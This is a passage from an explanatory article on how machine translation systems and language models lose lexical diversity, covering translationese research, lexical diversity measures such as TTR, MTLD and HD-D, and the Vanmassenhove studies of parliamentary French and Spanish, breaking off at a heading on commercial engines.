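# Lexical Diversity Loss in Machine-Generated Text and Machine Translation

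## What are lexical diversity and machine translationese?

Lexical diversity is the range and evenness of the different words in a text or a collection of texts. Machine translation systems often use fewer different words than human translators do, and there is a similar concern that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may reduce lexical diversity in ordinary prose. In translation, such a loss can occur when a word has many possible translations. For example, in *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) found the English word "picture" rendered as "imagen", "imágenes", "visión", "foto", "fotos" and "fotografías", among others, in the human-written Spanish text of the European Parliament's proceedings.

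Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write "imagen" 50 times in a hundred, "foto" 30 times, "fotografía" 15 times and "visión" 5 times, and that nothing in the sentence shows which word the human picked. A system that always writes "imagen" will agree with the human half the time, and no other policy does better. A system that chooses words in the same proportions as people will agree only 36.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365). Maximizing agreement with the human therefore means always choosing the most common word, and the other three usable words disappear. Any one "imagen" may be a good translation, so a reader can see the loss only by looking at all hundred sentences together.

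*Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (Kunilovskaya, 2026) measures this kind of choice with entropy, which rises when a source word has more translations and when their shares are more equal. The entropy is about 1.65 bits for the invented shares and zero for the system that always writes "imagen".

Researchers who count words distinguish tokens from types. A token is a single occurrence of a word in a text, and a type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs. "The picture shows the house and the garden" has eight tokens and six types, because "the" occurs three times. Some researchers count every written form as a separate type, so the Spanish word "imagen" and its plural "imágenes" are two types. Others first reduce each form to its dictionary headword, or lemma, which makes them one type.

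Most types are rare. *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) uses about 1.5 million English–French sentence pairs from the same parliamentary proceedings, and the human French side alone contains 131,104 types. The 1,000 most common types cover 79.8% of the tokens, and the next 1,000 cover another 6.6%. The remaining 129,000 or so cover the other 13.6%, and these many rare words form the long tail. A system could lose a large part of the tail without a reader noticing on any single page.

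Within-text diversity is the variety of words inside one text, and corpus-level diversity is the variety across a whole collection. One reason to distinguish them is that a collection can be higher on one and lower on the other. For example, a hundred machine essays might all use the same 300 types (distinct words), while a hundred human essays use only 250 types each, 20 of which appear in no other essay. Each machine essay would use more types than any human essay, but the machine collection would have 300 types in total and the human collection at least 2,000.

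### Translationese before machines

Human translators leave marks on their language too. These marks are usually called translationese, a term that goes back to *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (Gellerstam, 1986), which compared translated with original Swedish. According to *Translationese and register variation in English-to-Russian professional translation* (Kunilovskaya and Corpas Pastor, 2021), Gellerstam found that loan words and colloquialisms occur with different frequencies in the two. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats Gellerstam's classic example. English often pairs an adjective with an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator might render this literally as "en fånig sak hände", but a Swede writing freely would more likely say "något fånigt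 hände" ("something silly happened"). Readers easily understand the literal version, but the frequency of such phrases shows that a text is translated.

Translationese is a statistical difference between translated text and text first written in the same language, and it is largely independent of quality. Kunilovskaya suggests that a text with no trace of it may be closer to an adaptation than a translation. Because the word is pejorative, Baker (1998), in *Réexplorer la langue de la traduction*, preferred "third code", the linguist William Frawley's term for a language that arises between the source and the target.

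Mona Baker also did the most to turn the observation into a research programme. In 1993 she proposed that some features are typical of translated text regardless of the languages involved, and called them universals. By 1996 the list had settled at four, which *Levelling-out and register variation in the translations of experienced and inexperienced translators* (Redelinghuys, 2016) describes. Simplification means that a translation tends to make the language or the message easier for the reader. Explicitation means spelling out what the source leaves implicit, for instance by adding an optional "that" after "she said". Normalisation means conforming to the typical patterns of the target language, even to the point of exaggerating them. Levelling out means that translations resemble one another more than original texts do.

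Researchers disagree about how universal these features are. Kunilovskaya and Corpas Pastor describe the results as mixed and contradictory across languages and text types. Redelinghuys looked for levelling out in translations by experienced and inexperienced translators and found little of it, since the translated texts still varied by register. Laviosa and Liu report in *Translation Universals* that the linguist Juliane House rejects the whole search, arguing that such features depend on the language pair, the direction of translation and the genre. Normalisation seems to be only a tendency. When Dorothy Kenny studied how one-off coinages by German literary authors were translated into English, she found that translators had replaced 44% of them with something conventional and kept the rest unconventional.

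The evidence is firmer for vocabulary, at least in written English. *Core Patterns of Lexical Use in a Comparable Corpus* (Laviosa, 1998) compared about a million words of narrative prose translated into English with about 729,000 words of original English narrative. The 82 most common lemmas made up 56.2% of the translations, while the 87 most common made up 51.6% of the originals. Translators therefore relied more heavily on a slightly smaller core vocabulary, a pattern found earlier in newspaper articles. The translations also had longer sentences, contrary to Laviosa's prediction. Five texts from Portuguese supplied 44.5% of the translated words, so a few authors and translators strongly influence the results. The cause of the differences remains unknown because the corpus contained no source texts.

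Baker suspects that translators unconsciously choose the safest wording because they know critics judge a translation differently from an original. Kunilovskaya used professional translation and interpreting between English and German to test a different idea, that translators save effort where the task is hard. Passages with complex source syntax and with words that have many possible translations tended to show more translationese, but difficulty explained only part of it.

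### What to compare a machine with

If human translators simplify, finding that a machine translation is poorer than original writing is weak evidence about the machine's own effect. Suppose a stretch of original Spanish contains 10,000 types, a comparable human translation 9,000 and a machine translation 8,500. The machine translation has 1,500 fewer types than the original Spanish, but 1,000 of those are also lost in human translation. The full gap of 1,500 matters for understanding what readers of machine-translated websites will see, while the remaining 500 is what the machine adds to the ordinary effect of translating. An essay that an LLM writes from scratch has no source text, so the natural comparison is with what people write when given the same task.

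Text that a study describes as "original" may include translations. Vanmassenhove and colleagues call their human data "original", but the parliamentary proceedings mix speeches in the speaker's own language with translations. Their comparison tests whether a system's output is lexically poorer than its training data, which is a fair question but a different one from whether it is poorer than untranslated French.

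Chesterman, in *Hypotheses about translation universals*, makes a similar distinction for human translation. Some claims compare translations with their sources, such as the claim that translations are longer. Others compare them with native texts in the target language, such as the claim that translations use fewer different words. To show that the source has distorted a translation, a researcher needs both comparisons, because the translation must differ from native texts in ways that resemble the source.

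### Narrow words and literal wording

Machine translationese is translationese in the output of a machine translation system. The term covers two things that the literature often conflates. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2021) use it for an impoverished vocabulary, whereas Kunz and colleagues study wording that follows the English source too closely. Gideon Toury had already described the two tendencies in human translation as separate laws. The law of growing standardisation holds that translators replace the particular relations of the original with habitual options of the target language, and the law of interference holds that the make-up of the source text carries over into the translation. Baker's definition of a translation universal excludes interference between particular languages.

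Low lexical diversity and translationese can occur separately. Spanish can translate "also" as "también", "además" or "igualmente", and a system that always writes "también" has a narrow vocabulary but is still perfectly idiomatic. Translationese can also occur with almost no loss of diversity. The translation system OPUS-MT translated "It's got good bones", a sentence about a house from Kunz and colleagues, into Swedish as "Den har bra ben", which refers to literal bones. The idiomatic Swedish is "bra stomme" (good frame). The error replaces one noun with another, so the number of distinct words (types) hardly changes.

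A phrase-based system (the statistical kind that preceded neural networks) may copy unknown source words into its output. This can raise the count of types, because each different English word copied into a French translation is a new type. Vanmassenhove and colleagues masked such words for this reason. A translation can therefore have many types but unnatural wording, or idiomatic wording but a small vocabulary. Sometimes one habit makes a translation both less varied and less natural, as when a translator writes "sak" for every English "thing".

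### From training data to text

A neural machine translation (NMT) system learns from pairs of sentences, usually a source sentence and its human translation, called the reference translation. Researchers later score the system against a separate set of references. An LLM learns from a huge quantity of running text, much of it from the web. Kunz and colleagues point out that for many languages, a large part of that text is itself translated.

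Before training, software cuts the text into subword units, which are whole common words and fragments of rare ones. Byte-pair encoding, a widespread method, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. In the 2021 experiment, 50,000 merges reduced 131,104 French types to 48,459 subword units. A system can still write a word that has no unit of its own by combining smaller units, but a rare word may require several choices in a row, while a common word requires one. The number of available units does not indicate how many types a system writes.

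Training then adjusts the model so that the unit the human wrote next receives a higher probability. The outcome is the model distribution: for any source sentence or prompt *x* and any beginning of an output, a probability for every possible next unit. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole output *y*:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

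Decoding turns a model's probability distribution into text, and it comes in two main kinds. Beam search, long the standard in translation, keeps a handful of partial outputs. At each step it extends them with their likely next units and discards all but the most probable handful. When the sentences end, it returns the most probable output it has found. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. If a model gives "imagen" a probability of 50% and "foto" 30%, and the rest of the sentence is equally probable either way, beam search always returns "imagen", while sampling writes "foto" about three times in ten.

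A base model has had only pretraining, and it continues text. LLMs usually go through more training before the public uses them. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests with good answers. Preference training then rewards the outputs that people, or a reward model that imitates their judgements, rate higher. Both stages change the model distribution before any decoding.

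Developers of translation systems have long judged output by BLEU, which measures the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. It averages the four shares and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the reference has "foto" and the system writes "fotografía", the system gets no credit for that word. With a single reference, BLEU thus rewards choosing the word the human translator most probably used, as in the opening example.

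Researchers in this field often call the result "bias", in the statistical sense. Vanmassenhove and colleagues define it as any systematic inaccuracy in one direction, so that something appears too often or too rarely. A system that writes "imagen" in 100 cases out of 100, where people write it in 50, is biased in this sense but harms nobody in particular. The same kind of bias can also have social effects. The human French data used by Vanmassenhove and colleagues contain "président" 93,774 times and the feminine "présidente" 1,490 times, and a system that drifts towards the more common form will eventually use the masculine for a woman who chairs a meeting. They had noted in 2019 that "I am intelligent" does not indicate the speaker's gender, but a French translation must use either "intelligent" or "intelligente".

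Variety may be lost at three points in the chain: training data, decoding and later tuning. In the invented example of "picture", the training data may already favor "imagen", say because human translators, or machines whose output ended up in the data, used it nine times in ten. Or the model may have learned the human proportions, but a search for the most probable sentence still returns "imagen". In an LLM, preference training may also have raised the share of "imagen" from 50% to 95% because raters liked the plainer word. Sampling would restore "foto" to its human share only if decoding were the cause.

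## How is lexical diversity measured, and when do the measures mislead?

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR), which divides the number of types, V, by the number of tokens, N. "The picture shows the house and the garden" has six types and eight tokens, so its TTR is 0.75. A text that never repeats a word has a TTR of 1.

The TTR falls as a text gets longer, because every new token raises N, but only a word that has not occurred before raises V, and such words become rarer. Suppose the text continues with "The garden has a wall and the wall has a gate". It now has 19 tokens but only 10 types, and the TTR is down to 0.53. In the parliamentary data of Vanmassenhove and colleagues, the human French has a TTR of about 0.003, because its 131,104 types share roughly 43 million tokens. That low value reflects the size of the corpus rather than a limited vocabulary. Two TTRs are comparable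 only if the texts are about equally long, so the measure can mislead when a chatbot writes 600 words and a student writes 300.

Several older corrections use roots or logarithms. Guiraud's R is V/√N, Herdan's C is log V / log N, and the Maas index is (log N − log V) / (log N)², where a lower value means more diversity. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (2024), tested them on 188 essays by Asian learners of English and 223 longer essays by European learners. One test shortened each essay by keeping one word in every two, three or four, so that the shorter versions still covered the same content. A measure unaffected by length should give every version of an essay the same score. TTR and the three corrections did very badly, while measures that first reduce every text to a common length did far better.

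### Holding length constant

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of *n* tokens, usually 50, along the text one token at a time. It takes the TTR inside each window and averages the results. If W = N − n + 1 is the number of windows and V₁, V₂ and so on are the numbers of types in them, then

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_W) / (n × W)

A text of 200 words and a text of 2,000 words both end up with the average TTR of a 50-word stretch.

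MATTR gives less weight to words near the start or end of a text because they appear in fewer windows. Bestgen demonstrates this in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* with a "text" of five tokens, "a r r r r", and a window of three. The windows contain two, one and one types, so MATTR is 4/9, or 0.44. If "a" moves to the middle, every window contains two types and MATTR rises to 0.67, although the words are the same. In an artificial text of 200 tokens with 48 words that each occur once, MATTR ranges from 0.18 when those words are all at one end to 0.34 when they are in the middle. Real texts are less lopsided, but Bestgen found that among 180 texts by learners of Italian, some had clearly more words that occur only once at the ends and others clearly more in the middle.

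MATTR also does not count repetitions that are further apart than the length of its window, so the score does not fall when an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction.

HD-D takes its name from the hypergeometric distribution, the mathematics of drawing items without putting them back. Imagine every token of a text on its own slip of paper in an urn. Draw 42 slips, count the types and divide by 42. HD-D is the average result over all possible draws. No actual drawing is necessary, because a type that occurs *f* times in a text of N tokens turns up in the sample with probability

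1 − C(N − f, 42) / C(N, 42)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types. As Bestgen recounts, the linguists McCarthy and Jarvis proposed HD-D in 2007 after showing that vocd, a popular measure that draws random samples, approximates it. Word order makes no difference to HD-D, and a repetition counts however far apart the two words stand.

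MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, works the other way round. It fixes the TTR at 0.72 and measures how many words a text can go before repetition pushes the ratio that low. The procedure is:

1. Start at the first word and recalculate the TTR after every word.
2. When the TTR falls below 0.72, close the stretch (a "factor"), and start again from the next word.
3. At the end of the text, count the leftover words as a fraction of a factor, (1 − their TTR) / (1 − 0.72). A leftover with a TTR of 0.86 counts as half.
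4. Divide the number of tokens by the number of factors.
5. Do the same from the last word backwards, and average the two results.

*Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French* (Treffers-Daller, 2013) illustrates the MTLD calculation with a phrase that McCarthy and Jarvis used, "of the people by the people for the people". The TTR stays at 1 for four words, then drops to 0.8 at the second "the" and to 0.67 at the second "people". That is below the threshold of 0.72, so the first factor closes after six words. The leftover "for the people" has no repetition and adds nothing. The forward and backward passes each give nine words divided by one factor, so the MTLD is 9. Ordinary prose scores far higher. An MTLD of 90 means that a text runs for about 90 words on average before its TTR falls below the threshold.

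The partial factor left over at the end of a text makes MTLD scores unreliable for short texts. Treffers-Daller calculates that half a factor at the end lowers the score of a 330-word text with eight full factors from 41.3 to 38.8, a drop of 6%. For a 100-word text with three full factors, the drop is 14%. Implementations also differ. Bestgen describes a version in which every factor must have at least ten words, so a six-word factor could never close.

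Researchers disagree about how well these measures remove the effect of text length. McCarthy reported that MTLD stays constant for texts between 100 and 2,000 words. Treffers-Daller tested this on 30 transcripts of students telling comic-strip stories in French, comparing a 300-word excerpt from the middle of each with the average of its halves and of its thirds. MTLD was 35.6 for the 100-word pieces and 34.0 for the full excerpts, while HD-D rose with length. Bestgen objects to this kind of test because cutting a text into pieces also removes repetitions that span two pieces. In the thinning test, HD-D was almost perfectly stable, and MATTR was slightly more stable than MTLD. Bestgen seems to be right about HD-D, since it is an average over samples of one fixed size. Anyone studying machine text can easily avoid this dispute by following Treffers-Daller's advice to keep the texts equal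 or nearly equal in length.

The choice of settings, such as a window of 50, a sample of 42 or a threshold of 0.72, can also change which text scores as more diverse. In a random sample of 50 words from a 300-word text, a word that occurs once in the text has a one-in-six chance of appearing, and a word that occurs 20 times has a chance of about 98%. In a sample of 150, the chance for the one-off word rises to one in two, while the chance for the common word rises only to nearly 100%. Larger samples therefore give rare words more weight. Bestgen found that some essays scored as more diverse than others at a small setting but less diverse at a large one. The practical effect in that study was modest. In the shorter essays, the correlation between HD-D and the essay's mark stayed between 0.29 and 0.34 as the sample grew from 24 to 240 words. The choice could matter more for machine text, where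 the suspected loss is among rare words. Bestgen suggests calculating HD-D at several sample sizes, or setting the sample to the length of the shortest text if rare words matter as much as common ones.

### Repetition and evenness

Yule's K measures repetition directly. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023), which uses it among many measures of patients' speech, gives the formula

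K = 10,000 × (Σ r²V_r − N) / N²

where V_r is the number of types that occur exactly *r* times and the sum runs over all values of *r*. In "The picture shows the house and the garden", five types occur once and one occurs three times, so the sum is 5 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 14, and K is 10,000 × (14 − 8)/64, or about 938. Apart from the factor of 10,000, K is very nearly the probability that two words picked at random from the text are the same word. A high K therefore means low diversity. Because the most common words dominate this probability, K changes little with length, but it also changes little when a text loses its rare words.

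Vanmassenhove and colleagues report Yule's I instead, so that a higher number means more diversity. They describe I as the inverse of K, but software often calculates it as

I = V² / (Σ r²V_r − V)

with types in the places where K has tokens. The garden sentence then scores 36/(14 − 6) = 4.5, while a true inverse of K would give 64/6, or 10.7. The difference matters because in a long text this version of I is roughly the square of the TTR divided by the chance that two words match. It therefore falls with length even faster than the TTR does, contrary to its reputation for stability. The published figures look like this version. For one of the translation systems, a recurrent network of the kind that preceded today's models, the TTR of the French output is 52% of the human figure and Yule's I is 23%. The square of 0.52 is 0.27, so most of the fall in I is the fall in TTR over again. Readers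 who see both measures drop should not count them as two independent findings.

Shannon entropy and Simpson's index are both calculated from the share *p* of each option, such as each form of a word or each name for a concept. Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, which rises with diversity. It is the entropy from the opening "picture" example in different units. Simpson's index is D = Σ p², the probability that two random picks are the same option. It is 1 when only one option is used and falls as diversity rises. Ecologists use both measures for species in a habitat. With a sample of two words, HD-D depends only on the chance that the two words differ, which is 1 − D for the words of the text.

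Vanmassenhove and colleagues apply the two indices to the forms of each lemma, such as the French "président". The table compares the human side of their data with the output of a Transformer, the neural architecture that most current systems use. It also shows how much each form contributes to H, calculated with natural logarithms, which reproduce the published scores.

| Form | Human count | Share | Contribution to H | Transformer count | Share | Contribution to H |
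|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| président | 93,774 | 96.38% | 0.0356 | 92,946 | 97.31% | 0.0265 |
| présidents | 2,029 | 2.09% | 0.0807 | 1,952 | 2.04% | 0.0795 |
| présidente | 1,490 | 1.53% | 0.0640 | 617 | 0.65% | 0.0326 |
| présidentes | 8 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All forms | 97,301 | 100% | 0.181 | 95,515 | 100% | 0.139 |

Entropy falls from 0.181 to 0.139, and the feminine singular alone accounts for about three quarters of the fall. Simpson's index for the human text is 0.9638² + 0.0209² + 0.0153² + 0.0001², or about 0.930, and for the Transformer it is 0.947. The change looks tiny, although the share of "présidente" has dropped by more than half. Squaring makes small shares almost vanish, so Simpson's index mostly tracks the dominant form, and entropy is the better choice for anyone interested in rare ones. (The formula for D in the paper is the reciprocal, 1/Σp², which would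 give 1.076 and 1.056 and would rise with diversity. The scores in its tables are the plain sum of squares.)

To score a whole corpus, Vanmassenhove and colleagues average H and D over all lemmas that have at least two forms. They leave out single-form lemmas because such a lemma may be either a rare word, which suggests a rich vocabulary, or a word whose other forms the system has dropped. As a result, a system that halves its use of a feminine form lowers the average entropy, but one that drops the form entirely may remove the lemma from the average, which then misses the loss. They also report about 79,000 single-form lemmas in the human French and 58,000 in the Transformer's. But this count falls when a system stops using a rare word, so it cannot show how many lemmas lost a form. The average also gives a lemma that occurs twice the same weight as a common one like "président".

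### Rare words and synonyms

The Lexical Frequency Profile (LFP) comes from research on language learners. Laufer and Nation sorted the words of a learner's text into four bands: the 1,000 most common words, the next 1,000, a list of academic words, and everything else. Weaker learners used a larger share of words from the first band. Vanmassenhove and colleagues drop the academic band and take the word lists from the human side of their training data, which avoids a mismatch between, say, a general word list and parliamentary speech.

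Drawing the frequency lists from the human text makes the test harder for the hypothesis that machine translation is less diverse. A text's own 1,000 most common words cover at least as much of it as any other 1,000 words, which biases the test toward finding the human text more concentrated. The machine translations still put a larger share of their tokens in the first band, which makes the result quite convincing. The Lexical Frequency Profile (LFP) is coarse, though. Replacing the 1,100th most common word with the 1,900th doesn't change it, because both words are in the same band. It also doesn't count types, so using one rare word a thousand times scores the same as using a thousand different rare words once each.

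None of these measures shows directly whether a system neglects usable alternatives, so Vanmassenhove and colleagues devised three that do. To compute them, they reduce the text to lemmas, look up the nouns, verbs and adjectives of the English source in a bilingual dictionary, and count how often each listed translation appears. In the invented example used earlier, human translators render "picture" as "imagen" 50 times in a hundred, "foto" 30, "fotografía" 15 and "visión" 5.

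Primary translation frequency (PTF) is the share of the most common translation, averaged over all source words. Here it is 0.5 for the people and 1 for a system that always writes "imagen". The cosine distance from uniform (CDU) compares the counts with a perfectly even split. For *k* options with counts x₁ to x_k it is

CDU = 1 − (x₁ + … + x_k) / (√k × √(x₁² + … + x_k²))

which gives 0.17 for the people and 0.5 for the system. Synonym TTR (SynTTR) is a type-token ratio that counts only the listed translations. It is 4/100 for the people and 1/100 for the system, and it is the only one of the three that responds specifically when a translation vanishes altogether.

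CDU is best when a text uses each translation of a word equally often, for example "visión" as often as "imagen", but Vanmassenhove and colleagues concede that the right distribution is almost certainly not uniform. A system could improve its score by overusing odd words. A more serious difficulty is that dictionaries list translations that are not synonyms. For the English "look", the Spanish list includes "mirar" (to look at), "buscar" (to search) and "esperar" (to hope or wait), which suits "look forward to". In the Transformer's Spanish, "mirar" appears 4,002 times, "esperar" 3,302 times, and the nouns "ojeada" and "mirada" never. Part of that distribution reflects how often members of Parliament say they look forward to something. The measures are therefore safest for comparing two translations of the same sentences, where the meanings to express are the same. An absolute value for one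 text is hard to interpret.

### One text or a whole collection

The choice of measure also determines whether a study examines diversity within texts or across a corpus. In another invented example, a machine writes ten 100-word texts and ten people write one each. Every machine text has 60 types, drawn from a shared stock of 150 words, and every human text has 55, drawn from a shared stock of 300. The average TTR is 0.60 for the machine and 0.55 for the people. If each set is pooled into 1,000 tokens and uses its whole stock, the machine's TTR is 0.15 (150 types) and the people's is 0.30 (300 types). The machine's texts are therefore slightly more diverse individually but half as diverse as a corpus.

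MTLD and MATTR measure variety within stretches of text, even when applied to a million sentences joined together. The human French in Vanmassenhove and colleagues' study has an MTLD of 119, so a typical factor closes after about 119 words and is unaffected by what the corpus contains a thousand pages later. This is why the Transformer's French is 31% below the human French on TTR but only 3% below on MTLD. The machine varies its words nearly as much as people do over a paragraph or so, but uses far fewer different words over the whole corpus. TTR, Yule's I and the third band of the LFP respond to the long tail of rare words, but only if the corpus is large enough to contain one.

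Pooling texts can also mislead. Ten essays by ten people on ten subjects will contain more distinct words than ten machine essays on one subject, regardless of who writes better. The pools must match in length, number of texts and subject. Whether they should also match in number of authors depends on the question. Ten essays by one person are the fairer comparison for a single model's vocabulary, but ten essays by ten people are the right comparison for a school where ten students have started using the same chatbot.

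### What to compare and what to count

Human texts differ so much in lexical diversity that the choice of human text for comparison can decide whether a machine text looks more or less diverse. Treffers-Daller collected stories in French from 41 learners and 23 native speakers, who talked about comic strips. These stories have an average MTLD of 40 when every distinct word form counts as a separate type. The parliamentary French has an MTLD of 119. A French machine text with an MTLD of 80 would score twice as high as the stories but a third lower than the parliamentary French.

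*GenTREC* (2025) reports that its LLM-generated documents, intended for testing search engines, had lower lexical diversity than the human texts in an older test collection on TTR, Maas, HD-D and MTLD. The human texts are mostly newspaper articles and government documents, so the result is good evidence that diversity falls when generated documents replace that collection, but weak evidence about how LLMs compare with ordinary writers.

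Diversity scores depend on whether inflected forms of a word count as separate types. The Spanish side of the same parliamentary data has a TTR of 0.0041 and the English side 0.0029, largely because a Spanish verb has dozens of forms and an English one a handful. Treffers-Daller mentions that children aged three to five who speak Emirati Arabic had vocd scores above 200, while English-speaking children aged seven to fourteen averaged between 40 and 73. These scores don't show that the younger children had larger vocabularies. In the French stories, reducing words to lemmas lowered vocd from 42 to 27 and MTLD from 40 to 31. It also made HD-D better at distinguishing first-year students, final-year students and native speakers, with the groups explaining 68% of the variation in scores instead of 59%, but it hardly helped MTLD.

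Lemmas are therefore the better unit for comparing learners. In machine translation, however, lemmatizing turns "présidente" into "président" and hides the loss shown in the table above, while counting forms mixes that kind of loss with the disappearance of whole words. A study of French or Spanish output needs to count both lemmas and forms.

Errors in a text can also raise its diversity score, as with the untranslated English words that Vanmassenhove and colleagues masked. Neural systems that build words from subword units can produce nonexistent words, which are harder to catch. If a translator writes "fotografía" correctly five times, it counts as one type, but if a system misspells two of the five in different ways, it counts as three. Measures that give rare words more weight are the most vulnerable, and Bestgen recommends large samples for HD-D on the explicit assumption that the rare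 words are correct and free of spelling errors.

Some variety comes from correctly spelled words that are the wrong choice. Translating "picture" as "visión" when it means a holiday photograph raises the word's translation entropy and lowers its CDU. A contract that calls the same person "locataire" in one clause and "preneur" in the next (both can mean "tenant") has more types but is a worse contract. A diversity score therefore needs a measure of quality beside it. In the experiments of Vanmassenhove and colleagues, the more diverse systems also tended to have better BLEU scores, so their extra variety is unlikely to have been mostly error.

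Even an accurate count covers only part of what people mean by diversity. Treffers-Daller notes that no independent standard exists for checking the measures, and instead compared them with scores on a gap-filling test of French. HD-D explained 62% of the variation in the scores, and MTLD explained 33%. This shows that HD-D is a good indicator of how well someone knows French, but it does not prove that HD-D measures diversity. It also provides no evidence about LLMs, which do not have a learner's difficulties with grammar and spelling.

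In *Capturing the Diversity in Lexical Diversity*, Jarvis (2013) borrowed from ecology to argue that diversity has several dimensions. Besides variability, which TTR and its relatives measure, Jarvis's model includes the length of the text, the evenness of the word frequencies, the rarity of the words, the distance between repetitions and "disparity", the degree to which the words differ in meaning. According to *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), a later version of the model has seven dimensions, including the number of different words. Disparity is the one dimension that none of the formulas above captures. A text that alternates between "picture", "image" and "photo" may have the same TTR, MATTR, HD-D and MTLD as one that alternates between "picture", "river" and "tax".

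## How much vocabulary do machine translation systems lose?

In 2019, Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate English into French. Its output contained only about a third of the different words in its French training data, but within any one paragraph its word choice was almost as varied as in the human text.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues used about two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament's proceedings for each of two language pairs, English–French and English–Spanish. They trained on about 1.47 million of each and kept almost 500,000 French pairs and 460,000 Spanish ones for testing, to make the test as varied as possible. For each language pair they built a phrase-based statistical system, which assembles translations from phrase pairs counted in the training data, a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word, and a Transformer.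 The neural systems worked with whole words instead of subword units, so that splitting words would not affect the word counts.

Each system then translated the English half of its own training data and, separately, the test sentences, which were not in that data. The training sentences are the easiest possible test because the system was trained on every word in them and on their correct translations. Any vocabulary lost on these sentences must therefore be lost either in learning or in the choice of the final sentence, but this test can't distinguish between the two.

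On the training sentences, the human French has a type-token ratio (TTR) of 2.93 types per thousand tokens, and the Transformer's French has 1.09, which is 63% lower. The recurrent network's French has 0.87 and the statistical system's has 2.64. The Transformer's MTLD is only 5% lower than the human text's, at 120.5 compared with 127.2. In Spanish, the Transformer's TTR is 69% lower than the human text's and its MTLD is 3% lower.

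Most of the lost words are rare. Vanmassenhove and colleagues divided the roughly 131,000 French types into common and rare ones at the average frequency, then checked which appeared in the output. The Transformer dropped three of the 6,743 common types and 87,558 of the 124,359 rare types, or 70%. The missing types make up very little of the text. If they occur five times each on average (an invented figure), they account for about 440,000 of some 43 million tokens, or one word in a hundred. A 120-word paragraph would then contain about one of them, and replacing it with a more common word would barely change the MTLD.

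The Transformer used 3,839 of the common words more often than they appear in the human text and 2,901 less often. The total increase was about 20% larger than the total decrease.

Vanmassenhove's (2019) doctoral thesis, *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, shows the same process in Spanish translations of "also". The human text uses "también" 90.6% of the time, "además" 7.2% and "igualmente" 2.1%. The Transformer used "también" 97.6% of the time, "además" 2.3% and "igualmente" 0.1%, and the other two systems had similar figures. Further systems, trained on machine-translated English, used "también" about 98% of the time. All the systems could produce "igualmente", but the Transformer used it about one-twentieth as often as people did.

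Part of the statistical system's high TTR comes from copying words it cannot translate. Vanmassenhove estimated how much this could matter using translation in the opposite direction, from French into English. The human English has 113,132 types. The statistical system's output has 106,441, of which 76,412 also occur in the human English. Even if all the others were copied from the French, the system would still have used far more English words than the Transformer (40,321) or the recurrent network (28,742).

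On the unseen test sentences, the Transformer's French had a TTR 54% below the human text, compared with 63% on the training sentences. This does not mean that the system did better on new material, because the test set is about a third the size of the training set and the loss looks larger in a larger collection. From the smaller collection to the larger one, the number of human French types rises 47%, from about 89,000 to 131,000, while the number of those types that the Transformer also uses rises 24%, from about 35,000 to 43,500. Because the system's vocabulary levels off sooner than the human vocabulary as text is added, a percentage loss of this kind holds only for a collection of a given size.

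The proceedings are only partly translated, so the thesis calls the human text "original training data", while the paper called it "human translation". Part of the measured gap may therefore be the ordinary difference between original and translated French.

### The 2021 repeat

Vanmassenhove and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with the same corpus and the same kinds of system. This time the neural systems built words from subword units, and the researchers replaced the statistical system's copied words with a single marker. They measured only the training sentences, but added translation into English. The table gives the French results of both studies.

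| French text | Types per 1,000 tokens, 2019 | Types per 1,000 tokens, 2021 | MTLD, 2019 | MTLD, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human side of the corpus | 2.93 | 3.02 | 127.2 | 119.4 |
| Phrase-based statistical system | 2.64 | 1.79 | 118.1 | 112.0 |
| Recurrent network | 0.87 | 1.56 | 109.5 | 104.9 |
| Transformer | 1.09 | 2.07 | 120.5 | 115.7 |

Between the 2019 and 2021 studies, the Transformer's loss on TTR halved, from 63% to 31%, while the statistical system's loss quadrupled, from 10% to 41%. The statistical system seemed to preserve vocabulary best in 2019, but the Transformer did in 2021. The 2021 study added subword units to the neural systems and the marker to the statistical one, and the reversal probably reflects these two choices more than any general difference between neural and statistical translation. The human text is the same in both studies but scores slightly differently,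 probably because the two papers divided it into tokens differently.

The 2019 ranking of systems and the measured size of the loss were therefore unreliable. The finding that every system used fewer different words than its training data held up. All nine measures in the 2021 paper support it, but the size of the loss varies widely between them. In French, 11.75% of the Transformer's tokens were outside the 2,000 most common words, against 13.61% in the human text. Its average entropy over the forms of a lemma was 3% lower, and its synonym type-token ratio was 19% lower. The share of the most common translation of each word was only half a percent higher.

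The loss also appears in English, where words have few inflected forms. Human-written English has 2.89 types per thousand tokens, compared with 1.74 for the statistical system translating from French and 1.50 for the recurrent network. Dropped word endings therefore explain only part of the loss.

The paper states that the statistical system ranks first, the Transformer second and the recurrent network last on all three of its synonym measures. In its French results, however, the Transformer scores higher than the statistical system on one of them, the synonym type-token ratio (12.25 against 11.87 on the paper's scale). These two systems are close enough on all three measures that their order matters little.

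### Commercial translation engines

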